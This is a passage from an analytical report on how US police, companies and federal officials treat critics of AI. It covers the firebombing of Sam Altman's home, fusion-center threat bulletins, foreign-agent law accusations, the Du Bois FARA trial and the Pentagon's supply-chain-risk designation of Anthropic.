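California charged him with offences including attempted arson and the attempted murders of Altman and a security guard. The state charges carry between 19 years and life in prison. Federal prosecutors also charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10 years, and damaging property with explosives, which carries up to 20. Craig Missakian, the US Attorney, promised to "treat this as an act of domestic terrorism", but neither federal charge is a terrorism offence. Prosecutors did not need the terrorism label in this case, because ordinary criminal law already allowed them to seek a life sentence.

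Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time and is now receiving treatment. On 8 July, the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial. The court also heard that he has a diagnosis that would let him seek treatment instead of prosecution, though the defence was not pursuing this, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). If his lawyer is right about the psychosis, ideology may explain his choice of target better than it explains the violence.

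In June, police were still investigating whether he had help. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that they were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout. The call is worth investigating, but it is very weak evidence of a conspiracy.

Moreno-Gama's links to PauseAI, a lawful campaign group, matter more for the category. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of advanced AI and runs a server on Discord, a chat service. The Decoder's *Molotov suspect who attacked Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that he posted there in early December, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." A moderator warned him that PauseAI bans people who call for violence. He later published an essay that praised a "Warrior" willing to kill for his ideas. After the attack, PauseAI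 removed him from the server. Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* reports that PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, another critic of the AI companies, condemned the violence.

The only person known to have challenged him beforehand was a PauseAI volunteer, so this episode is at least as good evidence against the view that PauseAI is a route to violence as for it. If such groups expect police to treat any contact with a violent person as proof of guilt, their moderators will have a reason to delete the evidence and keep quiet.

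Two days after the firebombing, someone fired a shot from a moving car outside Altman's home. Police arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge of a firearm, which does not imply that they aimed at anyone. Unless a motive emerges, that incident should not count as an anti-AI attack. The shooting at an Indianapolis councillor's house, where the attackers left a note about data centers, was clearly political intimidation. The firebombing and the Indianapolis shooting, which happened within one year and one of which was allegedly an attempt to kill, justify protecting likely targets and investigating threats, but they are not evidence of an organised movement.

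### The researchers behind the category

Academics were studying violence against technology well before the AI boom. Most of them begin with Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people in the United States between 1978 and 1995. Kaczynski argued that nobody controls the industrial system any longer and that humans are badly adapted to life in it. *Stop the Machines*, by the extremism researcher Mauro Lubrano, traces similar ideas through insurrectionary anarchists, "eco-extremists" and eco-fascists. These movements all see technology as one vast machine that people can only dismantle as a whole, though they disagree about almost everything else.

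GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), an article from an academic network on extremism, distinguishes people who ultimately want to destroy technology from extremists who borrow anti-technology themes for another cause. A neo-Nazi who wants to attack the power grid to start a race war belongs in the second group. Police would presumably be watching him already, so the new category matters most for people like Moreno-Gama, who have a single grievance and no link to an older movement.

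GNET also cites a survey study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. This association cannot show that one causes the other, since general distrust or isolation could produce both. People who tell a pollster that violence is sometimes justified also almost never commit any. GNET describes public grievances about technology as legitimate, but a one-page police bulletin based on its long article could easily omit that qualification.

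Private analysts supply some of the information behind this category. Attack of the Fanboy reports that SITE Intelligence, a company founded by the terrorism analyst Rita Katz, sent bulletins to fusion centers about a "neo-Luddite" Discord server. The company said conversations there had turned violent and that one user had called for attacks on technology executives and power plants. If that is accurate, police should know about the user. But it is weak evidence about everyone else on the server, and a firm that sells warnings has little reason to understate a threat.

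Lubrano's work has also reached the police through an invitation to one of his lectures, which circulated among fusion centers. He seems uneasy about how they might use his work. He told WIRED that anti-technology violence is unacceptable but "should not be used as an excuse to securitize AI and emerging technologies". By "securitize" he means treating a political question as a matter of national security, which tends to end debate about it. Police should take this warning seriously, since his own work supports the idea that the threat exists.

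Civil liberties lawyers object to the whole approach. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, called worries about data centers "legitimate, popular political concerns". Spencer Reynolds of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund told WIRED that the reports belong to a "long tradition" of agencies treating protest or strong opinions as precursors to violence. Sledge and Biddle's examples of that tradition include fusion center warnings about Black Lives Matter and opponents of oil pipelines. In 2010 the governor of Pennsylvania apologised because the state's homeland security office had paid a private firm for alarming reports on groups including opponents of fracking.

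Reynolds predicts more surveillance and prosecution as opposition to AI grows. The history makes this plausible, though the public evidence so far supports his prediction about surveillance more than his prediction about prosecution.

### From a tip to a database

A bulletin about a general threat usually names no suspects. A suspicious activity report can, and it turns an officer's vague concern into a searchable record. Suppose a woman who opposes a data center photographs its electrical substation from a public road to show her neighbours how big it is. A guard notices and calls the police. The report may then take the following route:

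1. An officer writes down what the guard saw, along with the woman's name or licence plate.
2. An analyst at a fusion center compares the report with a federal list of 16 kinds of behaviour that can precede terrorism. Photography and observation are both on it.
3. If the analyst sees a possible link to terrorism, they put the report into a national system that the FBI and the fusion centers can search.
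4. FBI agents or local police decide whether to follow it up. They may check other records, visit the woman, or do nothing.

The Northern Virginia center probably took its two suspicious activities from this federal list, which is years older than the dispute over AI data centers. That makes the leaked document less sinister than it first looks, but it also means the problem will remain even if police drop the phrase "anti-tech violent extremism".

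Step 3 requires less evidence than many people would expect. A federal regulation, 28 CFR Part 23, governs criminal intelligence databases that state and local agencies run with certain federal grants. It lets an agency keep criminal intelligence on a person only if the agency has reasonable suspicion, meaning enough facts for a trained officer to believe there is a reasonable possibility that the person is involved in a definable crime. The agency may not record anyone's political views or associations unless they relate directly to criminal conduct and it has reasonable suspicion about that person. It must delete the information within five years unless a review shows that it still meets the standard.

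Officials treat suspicious activity reports as tips, which this rule does not cover. The federal standard for sharing them requires only that the behaviour be "reasonably indicative" of planning for terrorism or another crime. In practice, this means that a reasonable observer could explain why the behaviour is worrying. Under the standard, photography and observation are generally protected activities, and analysts are supposed to leave them out unless specific facts suggest that they are not innocent. Analysts should therefore leave out the woman's picture of a substation, but an anxious analyst might include it if she also photographed the cameras and the fence because they were in the way.

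A lower threshold makes sense because tips arrive before there is evidence. If police had to delete each weak tip, they couldn't notice that three of them concerned the same man buying chemicals. But a tip can stay in the system long after it stops being useful. Reynolds calls the reports "incredibly unreliable" and says their volume lets officers "inject their own biases".

People in the database normally don't know they are in it and have no tribunal to appeal to. James Prigoff, a photographer of public art, photographed a famous painted gas tank in Boston in 2004. He found out he was in the database only because agents came to his home in Sacramento. He and four other men later sued over the federal standard, arguing that the government should have required reasonable suspicion. In *Gill v. Department of Justice* (2019), a federal appeals court ruled against them and accepted that officials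 could set a lower standard for tips than for criminal intelligence.

The best official evidence on whether fusion centers produce useful intelligence is a review that Senate subcommittee investigators published in 2012. They examined 610 draft reports that DHS staff at the centers had filed over 13 months in 2009 and 2010, and could not find one that had uncovered a terrorist threat. DHS disputed the findings, and the centers may have improved since. But the Philadelphia bulletin, which includes a meme and science fiction, has the faults the investigators described.

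### Why weak indicators find mostly innocent people

Even careful analysts would have trouble identifying violent opponents of AI, because there are so few of them. The following example uses invented numbers that favor the police. Suppose a million people oppose AI, 20 of them are planning violence, and analysts have an indicator that flags 90 percent of the planners and only 1 percent of everyone else.

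The indicator flags 18 of the 20 planners. It also flags 1 percent of the other 999,980 people, or about 10,000. Police now have a list of about 10,018 people, 18 of whom are planners, or about 1 in 557. If each person takes ten hours to check, the list would occupy 50 full-time officers for a year, and they would not find the two planners the indicator missed.

Even with a better indicator, most of the people flagged would pose no threat. If it wrongly flagged only 1 person in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, the list would shrink to about 1,018 names, and 1 in 57 would be a real threat. Real indicators are much less accurate. Flagging everyone who attends a public meeting about a data center, for example, would include nearly all of the active local opponents and might miss a lone attacker who never goes to meetings.

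The original indicator works better if police start with a smaller group, such as 1,000 people who have made explicit threats. Suppose 10 of them are planning violence. With its 1 percent error rate, the indicator would flag 9 of the planners and about 10 of the others, so almost half of the people flagged would be planning violence. This is the practical case for the reasonable-suspicion rule, which requires officers to have some evidence of a crime before they collect names. They then start with a group in which a warning sign is informative.

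The *Dune* references illustrate the problem. In the novel's history, humans destroyed all thinking machines in the Butlerian Jihad. The Philadelphia analysts cited allusions to this war as an indicator in December 2025, and Moreno-Gama's Discord name was "Butlerian Jihadist". The indicator fit a man police later arrested for a firebombing, but it also fits many fans of a bestselling novel who have never threatened anyone. His remark that it was time to act was more informative, and the moderator who saw it responded to that remark.

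Supporters of wide monitoring can reply that a false alarm does an innocent person little harm if an officer checks the name, finds nothing and deletes the record, while someone dies if police miss a killer. The argument holds if police do delete the record, the check is discreet, and people don't change their behaviour because they expect it. But the Senate investigators also found in 2012 that some of the draft reports concerned activity the Constitution protects, which gives reason to doubt that officers always discard records of innocent people.

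### Companies that watch their critics

AI companies have good reason to look for threats, particularly after someone arrived at OpenAI's headquarters with kerosene. They also face fewer restrictions than the police when they do so. The First Amendment limits the government, not private firms, and 28 CFR Part 23 does not apply to a corporate security team that reads public posts. If that team sends its findings to a fusion center, police can receive information they could not easily have justified collecting themselves.

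*Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) made one such allegation in September 2026. The claim is unconfirmed, and it remains an allegation without Anthropic's own account of the system. The headline could describe either a tool that searches for threats to staff or one that builds profiles of campaigners. The difference depends on whom the company includes, whether it keeps files on named people, how long it keeps them and who else receives them. The number of people included could be large, since the same article reports that 52 percent of Americans worry about AI.

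Keeping files on peaceful critics would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's public support for outside scrutiny of AI companies. Many large companies track threats and the general mood of protest movements, and Anthropic would be doing the same if its monitoring went no further. It could help clarify which it is doing by publishing the rules for what its staff may collect.

Information could also pass more easily between companies and the government if AI were designated critical infrastructure. In his November 2026 account of the lobbying for that status, Boguslaw cites *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation, as an example. The example is a little misleading, because this nonprofit campaigns for regulation of AI companies. The paper's executive summary focuses on attackers who corrupt a model's training data, copy the model or tamper with its supply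 chain, and it does not mention protesters.

The paper relies on four tests from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency: AI must be a coherent sector, its disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must leave a gap, and the sector must benefit from coordination. AI plausibly passes all four. Hospitals, banks and the armed forces increasingly depend on models from a handful of companies, so one flaw can spread widely. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) argues that no federal agency is responsible for leading the response when someone targets a data center. CyberScoop reports that foreign governments are already attacking data centers, over networks and physically.

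There is a serious security argument for the designation, and Boguslaw's unnamed sources have not shown that its supporters want to use it to watch critics. But the surveillance they fear could happen whatever the supporters intend. A 2002 law can exempt information about the security of critical infrastructure from public-records requests when a company volunteers it to the government. If a company submitted a list of "threats" that included the organisers of a protest, those organisers might never be able to find out. Congress could reduce the risk by limiting what companies share to technical data about attacks and specific threats of violence, since stopping hackers from corrupting a model does not require the names of residents who spoke at a zoning meeting.

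### Whether monitoring silences people

The strongest objection to this monitoring is its chilling effect, which is hard to measure because researchers have to count things that people did not do. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, estimated one such effect in *Chilling Effects* (2016). In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how much internet traffic the agency was collecting. Penney studied whether people then avoided reading about subjects that might look suspicious.

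He chose 48 English Wikipedia articles on topics such as al-Qaeda, the Taliban and car bombs, using a list of keywords that DHS employees looked for on social media. He collected monthly page views from January 2012 to August 2014. He used an interrupted time series, which estimates the trend before an event and tests whether its level or slope changes afterwards. This is better than comparing averages, which could make a decline already under way look like an effect of the event.

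Views had been rising and reached about 3 million a month just before the revelations. Within two months they had dropped by roughly a quarter, to about 2.2 million. They later dipped below 2 million and were still under 2.5 million at the end of the period. Penney found both an immediate drop and a change in the longer trend. Articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same pattern, which makes it less likely that Wikipedia was simply losing readers.

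The study has limits. Penney had only total page views, so he could not tell who stopped reading or why, and many readers of the English Wikipedia live outside the United States. News may also explain part of the drop, since the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent people to articles about terrorism, and their interest would have faded by the summer anyway. Penney also measured private reading after a worldwide scandal about mass surveillance. A leaked police bulletin about data centers is much less well known, though it is also much more personal for the people who attend the meetings in question.

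An experiment can deal with some of these problems. Elizabeth Stoycheff, a communication researcher, showed some of her 255 participants a reminder that the NSA monitors online activity, then asked all participants whether they would comment on a Facebook post about American air strikes. In *Under Surveillance* (2016), she reports that the reminder made some people, mainly those who thought the surveillance was justified, less willing to voice an opinion they believed to be unpopular. Participants only said what they would do in a hypothetical situation, so the size of the effect in real life is uncertain.

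Neither study concerned critics of AI, so applying them here takes some guesswork. Stoycheff's evidence suggests that a resident who opposes a local data center may be fairly hard to frighten, since Tom's Hardware reports that seven in ten Americans would oppose one near their homes. Someone who believes that AI could end humanity seems more likely to keep quiet, because fewer people hold that opinion and one of them is now accused of attempted murder.

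Silence of this kind could also harm security. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports that some experts think talk of AI as inevitable creates desperation. If they are right, public meetings where residents can still stop a project give those residents a reason to stick to lawful politics. Police who scare people away from such meetings would remove one of the better protections against the violence they are trying to prevent.

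## Accusing critics of acting for a foreign power

A number of politicians in Washington suspect that critics of AI are working for China. Two federal laws let prosecutors pursue people who secretly act for a foreign power: the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) and section 951 of the federal criminal code. Neither covers people who merely agree with a foreign government. By late November 2026, no one was publicly known to have been charged under either law for criticising AI, but members of Congress had asked for investigations and President Trump had written of traitors.

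### What FARA covers

Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) in 1938 to expose Nazi propagandists. People may campaign for a foreign client if they register with the Justice Department, report their activities and income, and label the material they distribute. According to the department's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the aim is to let the public know who is behind attempts to influence opinion and policy. That is reasonable, since someone reading an article against data centers would want to know if a foreign ministry had paid for it.

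The foreign party, which the law calls the principal, can be a government, political party, company, nonprofit or individual in any foreign country, including a US ally. An American citizen who lives permanently overseas can also be a foreign principal.

*FARA's Future*, an October 2026 briefing by the law firm WilmerHale published on Mondaq, quotes the statute as defining an agent as someone who does certain work "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of a foreign principal. The order or request can also come through an intermediary, if the principal directs the intermediary or pays for a large part of what it does. Foreign funding therefore matters, but a grant doesn't make the recipient an agent unless the principal or such an intermediary also asked for the work.

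FARA covers almost any political work for a foreign principal, including attempts to influence federal officials or any section of the American public on the policies of the United States. It also covers publicity work and raising or handing out money for the principal. A national campaign to halt data centers plainly concerns a policy of the United States, though a county zoning vote arguably does not.

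Several groups are exempt from registering, including diplomats, lawyers representing clients in court, and people whose work is purely commercial, academic or religious. Another exemption covers activities that do not mainly serve a foreign interest. People who lobby for foreign clients other than governments can often register under a less demanding law for lobbyists instead. In August 2026 the department said it planned to widen the exemptions that corporations and law firms commonly use, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward With Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026). Those changes would probably do little to help a protest group.

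Wilfully failing to register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) carries up to five years in prison. The Justice Department can also sue to make someone register, without proving a crime. Anyone in doubt can ask for an advisory opinion under 28 CFR 5.2, but the request has to describe an actual relationship, so a protester with no foreign contacts has nothing to submit. People who can't request an opinion can still learn from the published ones, 199 of which are indexed on FARA.us, a website about the statute.

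### Section 951

Section 951 makes it a crime to act in the United States as an agent of a foreign government without first notifying the Attorney General. It is narrower than FARA because only a foreign government or its officials can be the principal, and the agent must have agreed to operate under their direction or control. But it covers any kind of activity, not only politics. The maximum sentence is ten years, and prosecutors mostly use the law for conduct close to spying.

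Eileen Wang, the mayor of Arcadia, California, pleaded guilty under this law in May 2026. Mondaq's *Former CA Mayor Pleads Guilty To Acting As A Chinese Agent* describes her conduct, which predated her time in office. Chinese officials sent her material for a website that posed as a news service for local Chinese Americans. She published it, made the edits they asked for and reported back on page views. Each of those steps is evidence that she acted at their direction. It would not have been a crime if she had written the same articles on her own initiative.

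### Sharing a goal and taking instructions

Suppose a woman in Ohio campaigns against data centers, and the Chinese government would like her to win. Whether she is an agent depends on what passes between them:

1. She reads an article in Chinese state media and repeats its arguments. Nobody has asked her to do anything, so she is not an agent.
2. She shares a cartoon from an account that claims to belong to an American mother but belongs to a contractor in China. The contractor has fooled her without recruiting her.
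3. An American charity that gets its money from a donor in Shanghai gives her group a grant for work it had already planned. Investigators will be interested in the grant, but it is not enough.
4. The charity asks her to hold a rally in Washington against a federal bill on data centers. This could make her an agent under FARA, even if no government is involved.
5. A Chinese official tells her what to publish and she agrees to do it. Both laws apply.

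The rally is the hard case because the meaning of "request" is unclear. In a 1982 ruling on an Irish American fundraising committee, a federal appeals court said the word's limits were hard to locate and placed it somewhere between a command and a plea. A specific instruction to one group counts as a request, but a public appeal to sympathisers everywhere probably doesn't. Much of what campaigners do falls between the two. If the British branch of an AI safety group emailed its American counterpart to suggest a joint protest in Washington, a literal-minded prosecutor could call that a request from a foreign principal.

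Officials have read FARA broadly before. Reason's *Does Reporting Bad News About the Iran War Make You a Foreign* (2026) reports that the Justice Department once made an American church register because it had brought foreign congregants to an anti-abortion march. This is a defect in the law, and it gives critics with foreign colleagues some reason to worry, but not critics without foreign contacts, even if Beijing wants the same outcome they do.

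### Senator Cruz and a British research centre

The first of these accusations against AI critics involved Britain. In a letter of 21 November 2024, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department about the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit that studies AI policy. The Centre was co-hosting a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute. Cruz wrote that the Centre should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) because it had commented on federal proposals, spoken at a Senate forum and lobbied policymakers in Washington. He added that its leaders were based in Britain and that its American branch was a shell with a "virtual office".

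These facts, if correct, show political activity by a foreign organisation, but not that the Centre was acting for anyone else. Cruz mentioned its "research collaborations" with the British institute but gave no example of an order or request from the British government. His argument is stronger if the Centre was the principal and its American branch the agent, roughly as *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024), a law firm's summary, presents it. But on that theory, nearly every foreign charity that sends an employee to lobby Congress must register or find an exemption. The statute may well mean that, in which case it is too broad.

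When quoting the statute, Cruz also joined two of its phrases with an "or" of his own, which makes it seem that an organisation qualifies if a foreign principal merely finances it. In the statute, the words about financing describe the intermediary who passes on the request.

Cruz's argument about the academic exemption was stronger. The exemption covers only people who do nothing but scholarly work, and he cited a 2023 opinion in which the department said that any political activity forfeits it. Researchers who study AI policy usually hope to change it, so they can't rely on this exemption. But Cruz spent much of the letter on his dislike of European regulation and of the Centre's interest in inequality, which have no bearing on whether the Centre was a foreign agent. No charge is publicly known to have followed.

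### The letters about China

By the summer of 2026, the suspected foreign power was China. The letter that the Office of Senator Cotton (2026) released on 10 June was mainly about Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai who funds left-wing nonprofits in the United States. Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote that Singham's network had opposed American AI infrastructure for years and that investigations had found the Chinese government to be the network's "ultimate paymaster". He also wrote that foreign-funded charities had reportedly given more than $2 billion to American advocacy groups, and that a "significant portion" had gone to groups leading the campaign against data centers. He gave no figure for that portion.

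There is some basis for investigating this. If Singham has settled in Shanghai permanently, he could be a foreign principal under FARA even if Beijing has never paid him. But investigators would need evidence that he or his network asked particular groups to campaign against data centers. Cotton noted that "no entity in the network has been charged" under FARA and treated this as a reason for a full investigation. The lack of charges could equally mean that nobody had found enough evidence to bring one.

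Six House Republicans led by Lance Gooden wrote to the department on 21 July (Office of Representative Gooden, 2026). They relied on two reports by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, the think tank whose work other House Republicans had used. One report named the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small American party, as the network's political arm. They also cited a Fox News report that the department had opened a grand jury investigation into Singham's funding of leftist groups. Such an investigation would be a serious step, because a grand jury can demand documents and testimony in secret, but it is not a charge. It also reportedly concerned his funding in general, not his views on AI.

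Gooden and his colleagues asked whether "any organizations engaged in lobbying or public advocacy" on AI infrastructure or export controls should register under FARA. They were wrong to start with the topics groups discuss, because the duty to register depends on whose instructions a group follows. Their wording would also cover American chip companies that lobby against export controls so they can sell to China.

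The department had earlier cut back this kind of work. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and told prosecutors to limit criminal charges under both laws to conduct resembling traditional espionage, according to Mondaq's *FARA Enforcement In 2025*. Seven months later Trump's NSPM-7 directed investigators back to FARA. *Companies Can Prepare For Likely Changes To FARA Regime* (Bowman and Ginsburg, November 2026) reported that nonprofits and others were still unsure of their legal position.

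### Trump's posts and the department's notice

On 14 September 2026 Trump wrote on social media about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, adding that "the only one that is happy about it is China". He ended with a warning: "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers, BEWARE!" In another post, Klippenstein reports, Trump described people who say that AI will destroy the world as "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause". Several days later he wrote that his administration would use the existing criminal and civil justice system to look for "BAD". In the posts Klippenstein quotes, Trump does not identify a payment, an instruction or a foreign contact.

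On 16 September the Justice Department published a notice reminding the public of FARA and section 951. The department said people must register when they act "at the direction or control of a foreign government or foreign principal". It also said it protects the "First Amendment rights of those who seek to express their opinions publicly". It promised that it "will not take action to inhibit anyone’s constitutionally protected right to free speech" and that its decisions would not be "illegitimately influenced by anyone’s political associations, activities, or beliefs". The Ritz Herald has the longest extracts from the notice.

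After those promises, the department said that someone acting as an agent of a foreign power may have to register or notify the government before taking part in public activity, including demonstrations meant to advance that power's "propaganda or other goals". The penalties run "up to and including a maximum of five years in prison", which is the limit under FARA and half the limit under section 951. The department invited tips about undisclosed foreign direction and referred people with questions to its FARA Unit or a private lawyer. Another passage, quoted in Mondaq's *DOJ Reminds Public Of Penalties For Unregistered Foreign Agents*, describes the two laws as a defence against foreign governments that use hidden agents to "illegally influence public debate, suborn sedition, or interfere with official proceedings".

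The published extracts do not mention AI or data centers. Klippenstein, who posted the document online, still reads it as a declaration of war on opponents of AI, because of the timing of Trump's posts.

His paraphrase leaves out the most important condition. He writes that anyone who publicly furthers the "goals" of a foreign power must notify the government to avoid prosecution. In the Ritz Herald's account, the duty applies to people who act as agents. The department's opening sentence mentions only direction or control, without the troublesome word "request", and a press release can't widen a statute in any case.

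Klippenstein's guess about the target is more plausible than his account of the law. *DOJ's Unusual Warning Puts Protests In FARA Crosshairs* (Izant and Turgeon, 2026) also describes the notice as unusual and connects it with protests. The notice mentions demonstrations, which a reminder to lobbyists to file their forms would not need to do. But AI critics are only one possible target. In May, after the journalist Tim Miller shared an account of an Iranian television report on the ceasefire talks, the White House suggested on X that he should register under FARA. Officials who saw foreign agents among critics of the Iran war may have had several movements in mind when the notice came out in September, or none in particular.

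The notice could still discourage lawful protest. A nervous organiser will remember the five years in prison more clearly than the assurance about the First Amendment, and a hostile neighbour could respond to the official invitation to send in tips. The department could have avoided much of this by adding a sentence saying that people who act on their own initiative have no duty to register, even if a foreign government agrees with them.

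### What China-linked accounts did

The best public evidence of a foreign operation is OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published on the same day as Cotton's letter. OpenAI had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One group, which it named "Data Center Bandwagon", probably belonged to staff at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. The users posed as Americans and asked ChatGPT for comments and comic strips that blamed data centers for rising electricity bills. Apparently fake accounts then posted the results on X.

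The other group mostly attacked American tariffs and technology policy. Its operators wanted cartoons that showed Trump but never China's leader, Xi Jinping. One described the accounts as a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. The operators also generated material to harass Chinese dissidents. OpenAI could not determine which institution they worked for.

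Neither campaign attracted much of an audience. OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" for the posts about data centers, and placed the tariff campaign in the lowest category of a scale of how far such operations spread. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) reported that the campaigns did not appear to have been effective. The operators had borrowed their argument from Americans, using a legitimate regional newspaper's reporting on the prices that a grid operator pays for generating capacity and linking to genuine news stories.

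OpenAI can see only what happens on its own service. It noted that Chinese planners prefer Chinese models run on their own machines, so it may never detect some operations. OpenAI has a stake in data centers, but it did not exaggerate its findings, and it called the argument over American AI policy a "legitimate debate". It did not identify any American campaign group as a participant. People who post from China under false names may be running a foreign operation, but their posts do not make any American a foreign agent whom prosecutors could charge.

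In polls, roughly two thirds of Americans oppose the rapid building of data centers. Polls can't prove where an opinion came from, and a well-funded network could amplify a popular cause. But posts that almost nobody read did not persuade that many people. The evidence supports the claim that people linked to China want to exploit the dispute, but not Trump's claim that a conspiracy explains the opposition. It also gives no reason to suspect any particular critic.

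The department brings cases when it has evidence of a relationship with a foreign power. The October briefing in Mondaq covers Wang's plea and the conviction of David Rivera, a former congressman who secretly lobbied for Venezuela in connection with a $50 million contract. It also covers Linda Sun, a New York state aide accused of taking direction from Chinese officials, whose trial ended with a hung jury. Prosecutors in each case claimed to know who had given the defendant instructions, and none of the cases concerned criticism of AI.

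### The trial of W.E.B. Du Bois

Prosecutors have tried to do without such evidence. In 1951 the government put W.E.B. Du Bois, the 83-year-old Black scholar and civil rights leader, on trial under FARA for circulating a petition. He chaired the Peace Information Center, a New York group founded in April 1950 by activists who feared that nuclear weapons would destroy humanity. The group distributed the petition, known as the Stockholm Appeal, which called for an absolute ban on atomic weapons. According to Bunk's *When W. E. B. Du Bois Was Un-American*, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French communist and Nobel Prize-winning chemist, launched the petition, and Pablo Picasso and Thomas Mann signed it. More than two million Americans also signed.

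The Justice Department saw the petition as Soviet-inspired propaganda and wrote to the Center asking it to register. The Center's secretary replied that it was an American organisation responsible only to itself. After a second demand, Du Bois asked the Attorney General for a meeting. FARA.us' *A Look Back* reports that he got no answer, and that weeks later he heard a grand jury was investigating. In February 1951 the grand jury indicted the Center and five of its officers, who each faced up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

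Their lawyers first argued that FARA violated the First Amendment. District Judge Alexander Holtzoff rejected this argument in *United States v. Peace Information Center* in May 1951. He held that the statute "neither limits nor interferes with freedom of speech" and only requires certain people to identify themselves. He distinguished working as a foreign principal's agent from making a public speech. He accepted that there would be borderline cases but did not think they made the law too vague. An AI critic charged under FARA today might therefore lose a free-speech argument early and have to rely mainly on the definition of an agent for protection.

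The trial opened in November before a different judge, Matthew McGuire. The alleged foreign principal was the committee of the international peace congress where the petition had originated. Prosecutors could not show that the committee had engaged the Center to do anything. They argued that it was enough for the defendants to have meant to spread the committee's message, even if the committee did not know it had an agent. J. Frank Cunningham, for the government, told the court that a person could be an agent by disseminating information for a foreigner, "not necessarily due to any agreement at all".

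McGuire suggested that, on this reading, Congress had said that salt could be pepper. Cunningham replied, "That's exactly what it did," according to the National Guardian's *DuBois and 4 go free; judge throws charges out* (1951), a report in a left-wing weekly that openly sided with the defendants. The main prosecution witness, former Justice Department official O. John Rogge, admitted that he himself had invited Du Bois to work with the international peace movement and that the Center had grown out of a meeting in his home.

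When the prosecution finished its case, McGuire acquitted the defendants without sending the matter to the jury. He said that sending it to the jurors would let them "speculate on a speculation".

The acquittal is a weaker precedent than it may sound. The Department of Justice complained in its *Report of the Attorney General to the Congress of the United States* (1952) that the defence had relied on a case decided before Congress changed the definition of an agent in 1942. The complaint may have been fair, since the early versions of FARA were very loosely worded. Critics today are better protected by Congress's 1966 amendment to the law than by the acquittal. The amendment requires a more explicit relationship between agent and principal, which should make the theory that failed in 1951 harder to argue now.

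Du Bois's case still closely resembles the present accusations. He wanted to ban a weapon in which the United States led the Soviet Union, so his success would have suited Moscow, just as a halt to data centers might suit Beijing. The Center had circulated a text from a foreign body, which made the case against him stronger in one respect than anything publicly alleged against most opponents of AI, but McGuire still found it insufficient.

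The defendants won their case, but this did not undo the damage, and newspapers had already portrayed them as Soviet sympathisers. When the first demand to register arrived in August 1950, Du Bois said he had to assume it was meant "to frighten into silence the voices of peace in America". The Center closed that October, four months before the indictment and over a year before a judge examined the evidence.

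## Supply-chain-risk designations: the Anthropic case

Officials can also put pressure on critics who sell to the government by no longer buying from them and telling others to do the same. In March 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and had said so publicly. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation. A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law, which was still in force in November.

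### Two powers to exclude a supplier

A foreign spy agency that cannot break into a military computer may be able to tamper with a component before the Pentagon buys it. Congress created the older of the two powers in 2010 to deal with this danger. The statute, now 10 U.S.C. 3252 (*Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*), covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system to spy on it or disrupt it.

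Congress enacted the newer power, 41 U.S.C. 4713 (*Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*), in 2018. Its definition of supply chain risk uses "any person" instead of the older law's "an adversary", and "manipulate" instead of "subvert". These differences later helped decide the Anthropic litigation.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Defense, the Army, the Navy or the Air Force | The head of any executive agency |
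| What it protects | National security systems and technology bought for them | Almost any information technology an agency buys |
| Warning to the supplier | None required | Notice and 30 days to reply, except in urgent cases |
| Milder measures | The official must find that none is reasonably available | The same |
| Review | A lawsuit, with limits if officials keep their reasons secret | A petition to the federal appeals court in Washington, and a yearly review by the agency |

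Both laws also require an official to tell Congress which milder measures they considered and why these would not work. This is the main protection against using the label as punishment, because the mildest way to deal with an unwanted supplier is usually to stop buying from it. Both powers cover only government purchases, so an official can exclude a company as a supplier or subcontractor but cannot tell contractors whom to deal with in their private business.

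### The quarrel over two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts that neither side disputes. Anthropic gave national security users looser terms than the public, and allowed them to use Claude for work such as offensive cyber operations. But its terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon seemed content with these terms. It granted the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

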